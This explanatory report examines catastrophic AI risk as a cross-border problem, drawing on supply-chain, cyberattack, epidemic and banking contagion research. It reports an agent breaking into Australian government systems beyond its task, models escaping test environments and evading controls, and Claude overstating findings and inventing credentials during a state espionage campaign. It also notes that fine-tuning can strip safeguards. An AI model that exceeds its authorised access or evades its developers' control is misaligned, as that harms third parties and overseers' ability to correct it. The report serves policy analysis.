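# Catastrophic AI risk as a shared problem between countries with uneven monitoring

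## What does it mean to call catastrophic AI risk a shared problem?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that the development, use or failure of artificial intelligence causes deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster or worse. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable systems, which researchers and lawmakers call frontier models. People use those systems almost everywhere. An accident or attack involving one of them could begin in one country and cause damage in another, whose government might learn of it only when the damage occurred.

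In economics, a spillover is a harm or benefit from one country's actions that falls on other countries. Interdependence is broader and means that what happens to one country depends on what other countries do or what happens to them. For both reasons, governments have argued for decades about how closely to work together on epidemics, bank failures and pollution. The debate about AI is newer, and people in it often mean different things by "catastrophic" and "shared".

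### How bad is catastrophic?

The most exact definition is in a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to have done one of three things in it:

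- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

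The 50-death threshold has no scientific basis. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill put the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, and legislators later halved the number of deaths. The single-incident rule matters more, because a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion and still fall outside the definition. A risk can also be catastrophic in law without being international, since 51 deaths in one Californian town would qualify.

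The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation that grew out of China's annual internet summit, uses a much looser definition. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines catastrophic and existential risks as those with major consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse" and that may threaten humanity's long-term survival. Its main examples are loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or model size, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It covers more causes of catastrophe than California's definition but seems to require far more harm. A gas attack that killed 60 people in one day would meet California's test, but few people would call its consequences difficult to reverse for humanity as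 a whole.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set a threshold between the two. They count an event as an AI catastrophe if its deaths, injuries or property losses match or exceed those of a major natural disaster, which they expect to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They regard this as consistent with both the Californian law and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. A threshold of this kind is the most useful for questions about what countries can do for one another, because it excludes ordinary software failures but includes disasters well short of human extinction, which emergency services know something about.

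### Four kinds of danger

One danger is a biological or chemical attack in which a model supplies expertise that the attackers lack. How much the model would help is disputed. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an expert assessment, notes substantial uncertainty because anyone building such a weapon still faces practical barriers that advice does not remove.

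There is more evidence for the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Frontier models can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. The World Internet Conference cites tests in which models given explicit instructions and network access carried out multi-step attacks on their own, against practice networks with no active defenders. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so the danger depends partly on whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first.

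Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the severe version that Zhang and colleagues describe, a system evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself to amass power. Nothing of that kind has happened. However, in several 2026 cases, which the World Internet Conference also cites, frontier models crossed the boundaries of a test environment and affected real systems. In one case at OpenAI, a model got around its controls. In others at Anthropic, staff had misconfigured the test environment. These cases are evidence that a model can get out of the environment where its developers meant to keep it, but they fall far short of a takeover.

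The remaining danger is an AI failure that involves no attacker or disobedient model. Hospitals, banks, power grids and transport networks increasingly rely on AI and may fail when it does. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that a small number of firms supply the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, with few alternatives. If many banks depend on the same supplier for core work, one interruption could disrupt them all at once.

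California's law largely covers the first three of these dangers but mostly leaves out the failure of critical systems, unless the model also attacked something or escaped its controls. The World Internet Conference puts critical systems in a separate category from catastrophic risk. This report includes them because a long failure of payments or electricity across several countries could easily be a major disaster. The categories also overlap, since a model that escaped control might well break into computers to avoid being brought back under control. Military AI raises further dangers, such as autonomous weapons that set off unintended escalation, which diplomats discuss mainly in separate arms control talks.

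### Three claims in one phrase

People who call catastrophic AI risk a shared problem may be making any of three claims. The spillover claim is that harm crosses borders. The exposure claim is that weak monitoring in one country raises the danger to others. The joint-action claim is that countries would do better to warn and respond together than separately.

Each of these three claims may be right without proving the next, though it is easy to treat one as following from another. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) makes all three. It argues that AI's risks inherently cross national boundaries, that a regulatory gap in any one country could therefore grow into a global risk, and that this shows the need for internationally coordinated governance, including joint monitoring and emergency intervention.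 The Conference calls the second claim the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows.

The spillover claim requires evidence of a route by which harm travels between countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives a small example in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and the chatbot gives patients wrong advice. The patients are harmed locally, but part of the cause lies in the United States. Other disasters may have no such route. A gas attack that kills 60 people in one city is a catastrophe, but it may harm nobody abroad.

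The exposure claim is a stronger one. Tran argues that countries with weak rules or little technical capacity may inadvertently become sources of harm, and that well-governed states stay exposed to them through shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains. This conceptual argument is based on how the parts of the industry connect, not on a count of cases. The claim holds in a particular case only if better monitoring in the weak state could change the outcome. If a country has no AI developers, large data centres or laboratories of concern, its failure to monitor may mostly endanger its own people. If officials in a well-equipped country detect a danger and don't act, the problem is how they used the information. The barrel effect, as the Conference describes it, concerns gaps in regulation rather than gaps in what a government can detect.

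The case for joint action depends on how it compares with national efforts, so evidence that national efforts fall short cannot settle it. The World Internet Conference argues in its 2026 report that no single country can easily cover the whole chain, from identifying a risk to responding to an incident. That seems right, but a joint system can also be slow, leak secrets, and raise false alarms in many countries at once.

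An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Arden and Belmar are neighbours that share a power line. An AI system that balances Arden's grid makes an error, Arden loses power, and two seconds later the disturbance blacks out Belmar's border towns. Belmar has money for either a joint warning centre with Arden or faster circuit breakers of its own. The centre would need an hour to confirm a report and pass it on. Joint repair would not help much either, because Arden's crews are busy at home and Belmar's can restore the towns in an afternoon. Belmar should therefore buy the circuit breakers, even though harm has crossed the border and the exposure claim may also hold, if better testing in Arden would have caught the error.

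Now suppose that Belmar is due to install the same AI system next week. A message from Arden within a day would prevent a second blackout that the circuit breakers would not stop. The joint-action claim is now true because the information can arrive before the harm and lets Belmar's government do something it could not have known to do alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause civilisational disaster, accepts that a single actor will struggle to manage some cross-border hazards, but holds that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere. Shared tests, common standards and the exchange of incident reports may be enough for some purposes, provided that the countries and companies where the hazard arises take part. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) goes further and suggests that transparency might substantially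 improve the whole system's ability to coordinate, even without any binding legal commitment.

### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

Countries could act jointly at any of three points in time, the first of which is monitoring. Monitoring is the testing, reporting and observation by which a government or company learns what AI systems can do and are doing. Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and at intervals afterwards. Governments may also run tests and collect reports of AI incidents, which are events where the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. Most AI incidents are far from catastrophic, so near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are valuable because people can learn from them without waiting for a catastrophe.

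Information about a danger is an early warning only for those who receive it while there is still time to act. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help in making a pathogen. If the developer tells its own government before releasing the model, and that government tells others, all of them have been warned. If the other governments learn of the finding only after an outbreak has begun, it can help explain the outbreak but comes too late to warn them. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents to domestic authorities, but these reports don't warn other countries unless someone passes them on.

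Emergency response means containing a harmful event, helping those affected and restoring what was damaged. For AI, containment might involve shutting a model down, returning to an earlier version or handing a task back to people. A developer can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. The response must then focus mainly on protecting the likely targets.

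China's Emergency Response Law divides the work a little differently. Zhang and colleagues explain that it has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. A Chinese standards committee applied the same scheme to generative AI in 2025. Putting monitoring and warning in one phase makes sense inside a single country, where one authority may do both. Between countries, it obscures a common failure, in which a government detects a danger but tells nobody abroad.

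### Who holds the shared view, and who doubts it

The World Internet Conference and scholars of cross-border harm such as Tran support treating catastrophic AI risk as a shared problem. The conference's AI safety programme includes Chinese companies and researchers from Europe, Africa and Latin America. Governments are divided. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and Donald Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Some of the doubt is about how likely catastrophes are and how they would come about. Tran acknowledges that technical and policy experts dispute both questions, and the World Internet Conference calls both uncertain. Other governments have more immediate concerns. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report observed that technologically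 advanced countries tend to focus on frontier breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security, while developing countries put access to the technology, training and local uses first.

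## How does a disaster in one country reach others?

Researchers have measured how harm spread between countries through trade in parts, connected computers, air travel and lending between banks in disasters unrelated to AI. How far the harm spread and what stopped it varied widely.

### Supply chains

When a foreign supplier stops, a factory that imports its parts can keep working only if it has stock or can find similar parts elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. At zero, the firm must combine its inputs in fixed proportions, so a carmaker with half its usual gearboxes makes half its usual cars, however many engines and workers it has. A firm with a higher elasticity loses less output from the same shortage.

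On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami left almost 20,000 people dead or missing in north-east Japan and shut down power stations and ports. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month. Container ships take several weeks to cross the Pacific, so US imports from Japan fell later, in April, by about 20 points. US manufacturing output fell by roughly one point in the months after the earthquake, and output of durable goods fell by almost two.

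*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used restricted US Census Bureau records to trace that drop to particular firms. It compared the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies with other multinationals in the United States, weighted to match them in size and industry. Inputs from Japan made up about 22% of the subsidiaries' input costs, against 1% for other firms. The records didn't include monthly output, so the study estimated it from each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico.

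The subsidiaries' output fell immediately, and by about the same proportion as their imports of parts. At the worst point, in May 2011, it was 53% below trend. The stand-in measure used for output seems to have been a good one, since actual production figures for the car industry show a 59% fall at Japanese-owned plants. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firms' labour and equipment. Economists usually assume a value of one or more. Because the subsidiaries could do little with their other inputs without the Japanese ones, they also imported less from third countries, and so passed some of the loss to suppliers who may never have dealt with Japan.

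These elasticities describe the first few months after a sudden shock. With more time, firms can redesign products or find new suppliers, and production at the Japanese-owned car plants was close to normal by September. The Japanese-owned firms also relied unusually heavily on inputs from Japan. Across all foreign-owned firms in the United States, inputs from the owner's home country account for about 12% of costs. The harm also shrank as it spread, from a 15-point fall in Japanese manufacturing to a one-point fall in American manufacturing.

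### Software

Malicious software can cross the Pacific in hours, much faster than the earthquake's effects, which moved at the speed of a container ship. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Economists have more closely studied the losses from another attack a month later.

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released a program now known as NotPetya, in order to cripple Ukrainian companies, banks and government offices. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, describe how it got out of Ukraine:

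1. The attackers planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine widely used for tax reporting. Foreign companies' Ukrainian subsidiaries used it too.
2. From a subsidiary, NotPetya moved through the parent company's network. It did so with Eternalblue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked that April, and with Mimikatz, which collects passwords from a computer's memory.
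3. On each machine it encrypted the data and displayed a ransom demand. The attackers kept no track of the decryption codes, so paying was useless.

Microsoft had already issued a patch against EternalBlue. NotPetya still spread through companies that had patched most of their computers, because it could enter one unpatched machine, take the passwords stored there and use them to get into patched ones. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The American drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines.

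Crosignani and his co-authors identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit, with reported losses of $1.8 billion. They then studied 233 customers of those companies, comparing the change in each customer's profits after the attack with the change at unaffected firms of similar size in the same country and industry. The customers' annual operating profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3% of their assets, or about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. The total drop in profits was $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses.

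The economists call this figure conservative, but it is also imprecise. The 1.3-point estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a tenth as large to nearly twice as large. The study also left out Ukrainian firms, hospitals and government agencies, so neither figure is the total cost of the attack.

Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit lost 2.9 points of profit, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. They found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, or on the suppliers of the companies that were hit. The affected customers drew on bank credit lines, for which they paid higher interest, and did not cut jobs or investment.

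Discussing the study, Gofman (2020) separated three ways in which a cyberattack can spread between firms: through their computer systems, through lost sales and through trade credit. Each calls for a different defence. Spare suppliers protect a customer from missed deliveries but do not stop the malware. A company can do that by dividing its network into sealed-off segments. Columbia SIPA (2022), Columbia University's school of international affairs, lists this among the lessons of Maersk's experience. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems.

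### Travel

Unlike the earthquake's effects, an infection does not necessarily weaken as it travels, because one infected passenger can start an outbreak as large as the one she left behind. The practical question is often when a contagious disease will reach other countries.

Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, found a way to answer it from airline traffic. Their network contained 4,069 airports, 25,453 direct connections and about 8.9 million passengers a day. Kilometres are a poor guide in such a network, because a busy long-haul route carries more infected people than a quiet short one. They therefore defined an "effective distance" for each direct connection:

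d = 1 − log P

Here P is the share of passengers leaving the first airport who go to the second. A smaller share means a greater distance. The formula uses a logarithm so that distances can be added along a route, since the probabilities of successive legs multiply. The effective distance between any two places is the total for the shortest path, however many legs it has.

Suppose that 1% of the passengers leaving a city fly directly to an island, while 50% fly to a hub, where 10% of departing passengers continue to the island. The effective distance of each flight is 1 minus the natural logarithm of the fraction of passengers who take it. The direct flight therefore has an effective distance of 5.6, while the two flights through the hub have distances of 1.7 and 3.3, for a total of 5.0. Because the route through the hub is effectively shorter, the disease will most probably reach the island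 that way.

In a simulated pandemic that began in Hong Kong, effective distance explained 97% of the variation in arrival times, while geographical distance explained 34%. Brockmann and Helbing also found a roughly linear relationship between effective distance and arrival dates in two real epidemics, the H1N1 influenza that spread from Mexico in 2009 and the SARS outbreak that spread from China in 2003. For H1N1, geographical distance from Mexico explained only about 4% of the variation in arrival dates.

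On this account, arrival time equals effective distance divided by speed, and the disease's properties affect only the speed. Health officials can therefore work out relative arrival times before anyone knows how infectious the disease is. A country at twice another's effective distance from the source can expect its first case after about twice as long. The same method can trace a pattern of cases back to its likely source. Brockmann and Helbing tried this on a 2011 outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany, using estimated food shipments in place of flights, and picked out the right district among 412 in three of the four weeks they tested.

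The real data were noisier than the simulation, partly because of uneven monitoring. A country's arrival date was the date of its first confirmed case, so a country that tested few people would have seemed further from the source than it was. The arrival date also doesn't show how many people will die. Chatham House cites an official count of more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths, far more than in any of the other cases here.

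Helbing hoped the theory would also help explain how computer viruses spread, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. That would require a map of the connections. Airlines have one, but nobody has a comparable map of the private company networks through which NotPetya spread.

### Finance

Banks lend to one another across borders. A bank that suffers a large loss may fail to repay its foreign creditors, or it may save cash by lending less abroad. Either way, people who had no part in the original loss find it harder to borrow. In 2007 and 2008, the US market in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) collapsed, causing losses at banks in several countries. Chatham House estimates that asset values fell by more than $2 trillion worldwide.

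*Global Banks and International Shock Transmission* (Cetorelli and Goldberg, 2011) describes how the 2007–09 financial crisis reached emerging economies in Europe, Asia and Latin America. Foreign banks cut their direct loans to borrowers there, and their local branches and subsidiaries cut lending too. Domestic banks, which had relied on foreign banks for some of their funding, then had less to lend.

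Contagion of this kind is hard to tell from a general slump, in which people everywhere want to borrow less. *Global Retail Lending in the Aftermath of the US Financial Crisis* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2011) separates the two by comparing two groups of German savings banks, which are local lenders. One group part-owned Landesbanken, regional wholesale banks that had invested heavily in American subprime debt, and the other had no such exposure. Demand for loans fell by similar amounts at both, but the exposed banks rejected substantially more applications. The difference was greatest at small banks and banks short of cash, and greater for mortgages than for consumer loans. Defaults on American mortgages could therefore lead a German bank that had never lent in the United States to refuse a family a mortgage.

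### Why dense links absorb small losses and spread large ones

Whether banks are safer with many links to one another or with few depends on the size of the loss, as Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. Economists had disagreed about this question both before and after 2008. Some argued that many creditors can share a loss that would ruin one of them, while others argued that more links give losses more ways to spread.

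In one model of financial contagion, every bank owes money to other banks and to outsiders, such as depositors, whom it must pay first. If a bank's income is *a* and its debt to outsiders is *v*, its cushion is *a* − *v*, and *n* banks of equal size have a total cushion of *n*(*a* − *v*). When one bank suffers a loss, and the banks owe one another enough for it to spread, the result depends on whether the loss exceeds the total cushion. If the loss is smaller, the safest arrangement is for every bank to owe an equal amount to every other, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to a single neighbour. If the loss is larger, both arrangements are among the most fragile, and a network divided into groups with only weak ties to one another is safer.

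An example with four banks shows why. Each has an income of 10 and owes its depositors 8, which leaves a cushion of 2 per bank and 8 in total. Each also owes other banks 12 and expects 12 from them.

In the first case, every bank owes 4 to each of the other three, and Bank A loses 5 of its income. A has 5 left and collects 12 from the others, for a total of 17. After paying its depositors, it has 9 for the other banks, so each receives 3 instead of 4. Their cushions cover the loss of 1, so only A defaults. In a ring, B would bear A's whole shortfall of 3 and default too. B could still pay 11 of the 12 it owes to C, and C's cushion would cover the missing 1.

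If A loses 9 and every bank again owes every other, A can pay only 5 of the 12 it owes, even if the others pay in full. Each of the other banks then loses about 2.3, which is more than its cushion, so it pays less to the rest, including A. A then has even less to pay them, and the shortfalls grow until all four banks have defaulted, with A paying the others nothing and each of them paying only 6 of its 12. Together the four banks have an income of 31 and owe depositors 32, so the loss has used up all their cushions.

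If the banks instead form two separate pairs, A brings down its partner B, but C and D lose nothing.

| Who owes whom | Defaults when A loses 5 | Defaults when A loses 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 4 |
| Ring | 2 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

Separating the banks into pairs protects C and D but leaves A's depositors with less. With the larger loss, A's depositors recover 7 of their 8 when all the banks are linked, but only 3 when the banks are in pairs. If the banks stand for countries, separation protects the others largely by leaving the people of the stricken country to bear the loss.

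The model leaves out government rescues, and the example also assumes that a failing bank can raise nothing by selling its investments. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the main result still holds when banks differ in size or several suffer losses at once. But the result depends on default: a bank with spare funds pays its debts in full until those funds run out, and only then passes losses on. In other work, they found that the density of links makes no difference when losses pass along in simple proportion, as in some models of trade between industries. The result may be a fair guide to other systems with a similar breaking point, such as hospitals that can take patients from abroad until their beds are full, but it does not hold for interdependence in general.

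### How connections protect

Links between countries also bring help. In *Globalized banks*, another paper on the crisis, Cetorelli and Goldberg point out that global banks can supply cash to a country after a domestic shock, when local lenders are short of it. Central banks also coordinated emergency lending in 2008. Such aid depends on helpers having resources to spare and being willing to share them. During COVID-19, many governments put their own supply of vaccines first.

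Foreign trade can protect a firm or expose it, depending on whether its inputs can replace one another. Suppose each of three countries has a 5% chance of a serious disruption in a given year, independently of the others. A firm that needs a different part from each has about a 14% chance of losing at least one part and being unable to make its product. A firm that can buy the same part from any of the three has a 1-in-8,000 chance of losing all three suppliers. This is why Boehm and colleagues warn that importing more inputs does not necessarily spread a firm's risks.

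Connection alone therefore does not show that a risk is shared. Maersk customers who could use several other shipping lines were as connected to NotPetya as customers who had no alternative, but they probably lost much less.

### Which dangers could take which channel

A biological attack could spread by air travel if the pathogen is contagious. Effective distance would then be especially useful, because nobody would have measured a newly engineered disease's properties. A chemical weapon, or a pathogen that does not pass between people, would do most of its damage near where it was released, but other countries might still lose supplies or investments.

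AI-assisted cyberattacks could spread as NotPetya did, through software to the companies they disable and then through supply chains to those companies' customers. An attack on banks or payment systems could also spread through finance. An AI system that had escaped human control would most likely spread through software too, because it would need other computers to run on. No past case shows how far it could spread, and its effects on trade and finance would depend on what it did on those computers.

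If AI fails in critical systems, the effects could reach other countries through supply chains and finance, for example when a port cannot load ships or a bank cannot make payments. A failure at a shared AI supplier could also hit several countries at once, and simultaneous losses are harder to absorb. In the example of four banks that all owed each other, the rest absorbed the loss when A alone lost 5. If A and B each lose 5 on the same day, the combined loss of 10 exceeds the total cushion of 8, and all four default.

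## How does AI carry risk across borders?

Trade, software, travel and finance already carried harm between countries, and AI adds new routes. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have broken into foreign computers without being asked. Spies have used an American company's model against targets around the world. Anyone in any country can now download models with serious hacking ability, though most evidence of that ability comes from tests. Countries that rely on the same AI model could also all be harmed at once if it fails, but this remains a projection.

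### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, to look into public spending on medicines. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare.

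Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. It obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or set up lasting access.

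OpenAI did not notice the Australian breach at the time. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an agent that had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse during the test. It later reviewed billions of past agent runs and found the Australian breach.

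| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the national cyber security centre receives a report | 88 |
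| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email about the breach to an address for security tips from the public, so it sat unread for a day and a half. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed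 data in at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

The damage was slight. Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and Kwon said the break-in was not very sophisticated. The case is good evidence that an agent can enter systems in another country uninvited, but it provides no evidence that one can cause a catastrophe. A similar break-in at a hospital network or a power grid's controls is still hypothetical.

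The route is new, however. NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through software that foreign companies had installed there, whereas OpenAI's agent needed only a website open to the public. Nobody in Australia had bought or installed the agent, so a rule about which AI products Australians may use would not have stopped it.

The record of what the agent had done was also abroad, on the computers of an American company, which took weeks to find it and weeks more to pass it on. The Australian prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that AI developers have the clearest view of how their models behave, and that more incidents are likely. Victims can still detect an intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face did without being told. Closer observation of either the agent at OpenAI or the server at Services Australia might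 have been enough to catch this one.

### Spies who rent a model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each intrusion. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

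The campaign was real, but the account of it comes mainly from Anthropic, whose model, Claude, the hackers used. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The evidence for later attacks is weaker. Booz Allen says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

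A group can rent AI to carry out an attack even if it could not build the AI itself. It needs no frontier developer, data centre or export licence of its own if it can open an account with a foreign company. The victims may be in a third country that has no say over the group or the company.

But when attackers rent access to a model, its developer can read the requests that reach its servers, link them to an account and close that account, as Anthropic did. It can also tell the victims. Monitoring of rented access by one company in one country can therefore protect organisations in many others.

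### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used on other people's machines. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights removes this limit, because other organisations can host and modify the model on their own machines. A large model still needs a lot of specialised hardware, so a lone attacker cannot run it on a laptop, but may be able to rent the hardware from a cloud company that has no reason to ask how it is being used.

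Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* why releasing a model's files is hard to undo. People can copy the files indefinitely. They can remove the built-in safeguards with cleverly worded requests, or cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection, since a developer can rarely enforce one from another continent.

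In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned that this did not prove the models safe, since they were improving quickly. The warning is fair, but it is a forecast about later models rather than a finding about those of 2025.

A model's capabilities can also spread to another country without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only access to the stronger model's service. Some of a model's capabilities may therefore leave a country as ordinary text, even if the government bans the export of weights and chips.

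How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, acted against distillation in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic renewed its complaints, and OpenAI published a report on its countermeasures. Some critics attribute the progress of open-weight models to distillation alone.

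佘 offers a counterexample to this charge. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the late summer, yet Moonshot released a markedly better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Moonshot had earlier credited Kimi K3's gains to its own design work. The example refutes the crudest version of the charge, that Chinese developers can only distil. It doesn't settle how much distillation helps, because Moonshot might have collected answers before the defences were strengthened, and the defences may not block all distillation.

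For a country with no frontier developer, the dispute matters mainly because it affects whether blocking distillation would give it more time before dangerous abilities appear in downloadable models. Blocking would delay them if distillation explains most of the catching up, but would change little if original research does.

### How much time the lag leaves

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so closed models give some warning of what will soon be available to anyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap on a composite index of general ability, counting the days between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model to score as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

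A government that relied on that figure of about three months to plan a defence would have had about a month less than it expected. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, which made the ability available to everyone only 64 days after it first appeared in public. The other 29 of the 93 days passed after that release.

The notice varies considerably between releases. Raschka counts 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in the middle of that range.

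The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of hacking and defensive skill. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result in October, before Moonshot published its newer weights.

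The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested those weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new practice networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so in this case the downloadable model trailed the closed one by about five months. In July, AISI had estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and it thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since. Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking skill in the spring of 2026, and by November models that anyone could download had made similar gains.

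If a developer releases a closed model with a dangerous new skill and an open-weight model later matches it, the time other countries have to prepare depends on the lag between the two models and on when those countries learn of the danger. The table assumes a lag of 64 days in general and 150 days in cybersecurity.

| When other governments learn of the skill | Days left, with a lag of 64 days | Days left, with a lag of 150 days |
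|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the closed model's release | 94 | 180 |
| 30 days after | 34 | 120 |
| 83 days after | None (19 days late) | 67 |

The last row uses the time OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. At that speed, a warning about a general ability would have arrived after the weights were available. An early message from the developer would nearly triple the time governments would have if they waited a month for outside testers.

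Even 180 days is enough for only some preparations. An agency can install an existing patch in days, or take a vulnerable website offline. But PM&C also recommends that Australian agencies replace outdated technology and move data into secure central systems, which usually takes years.

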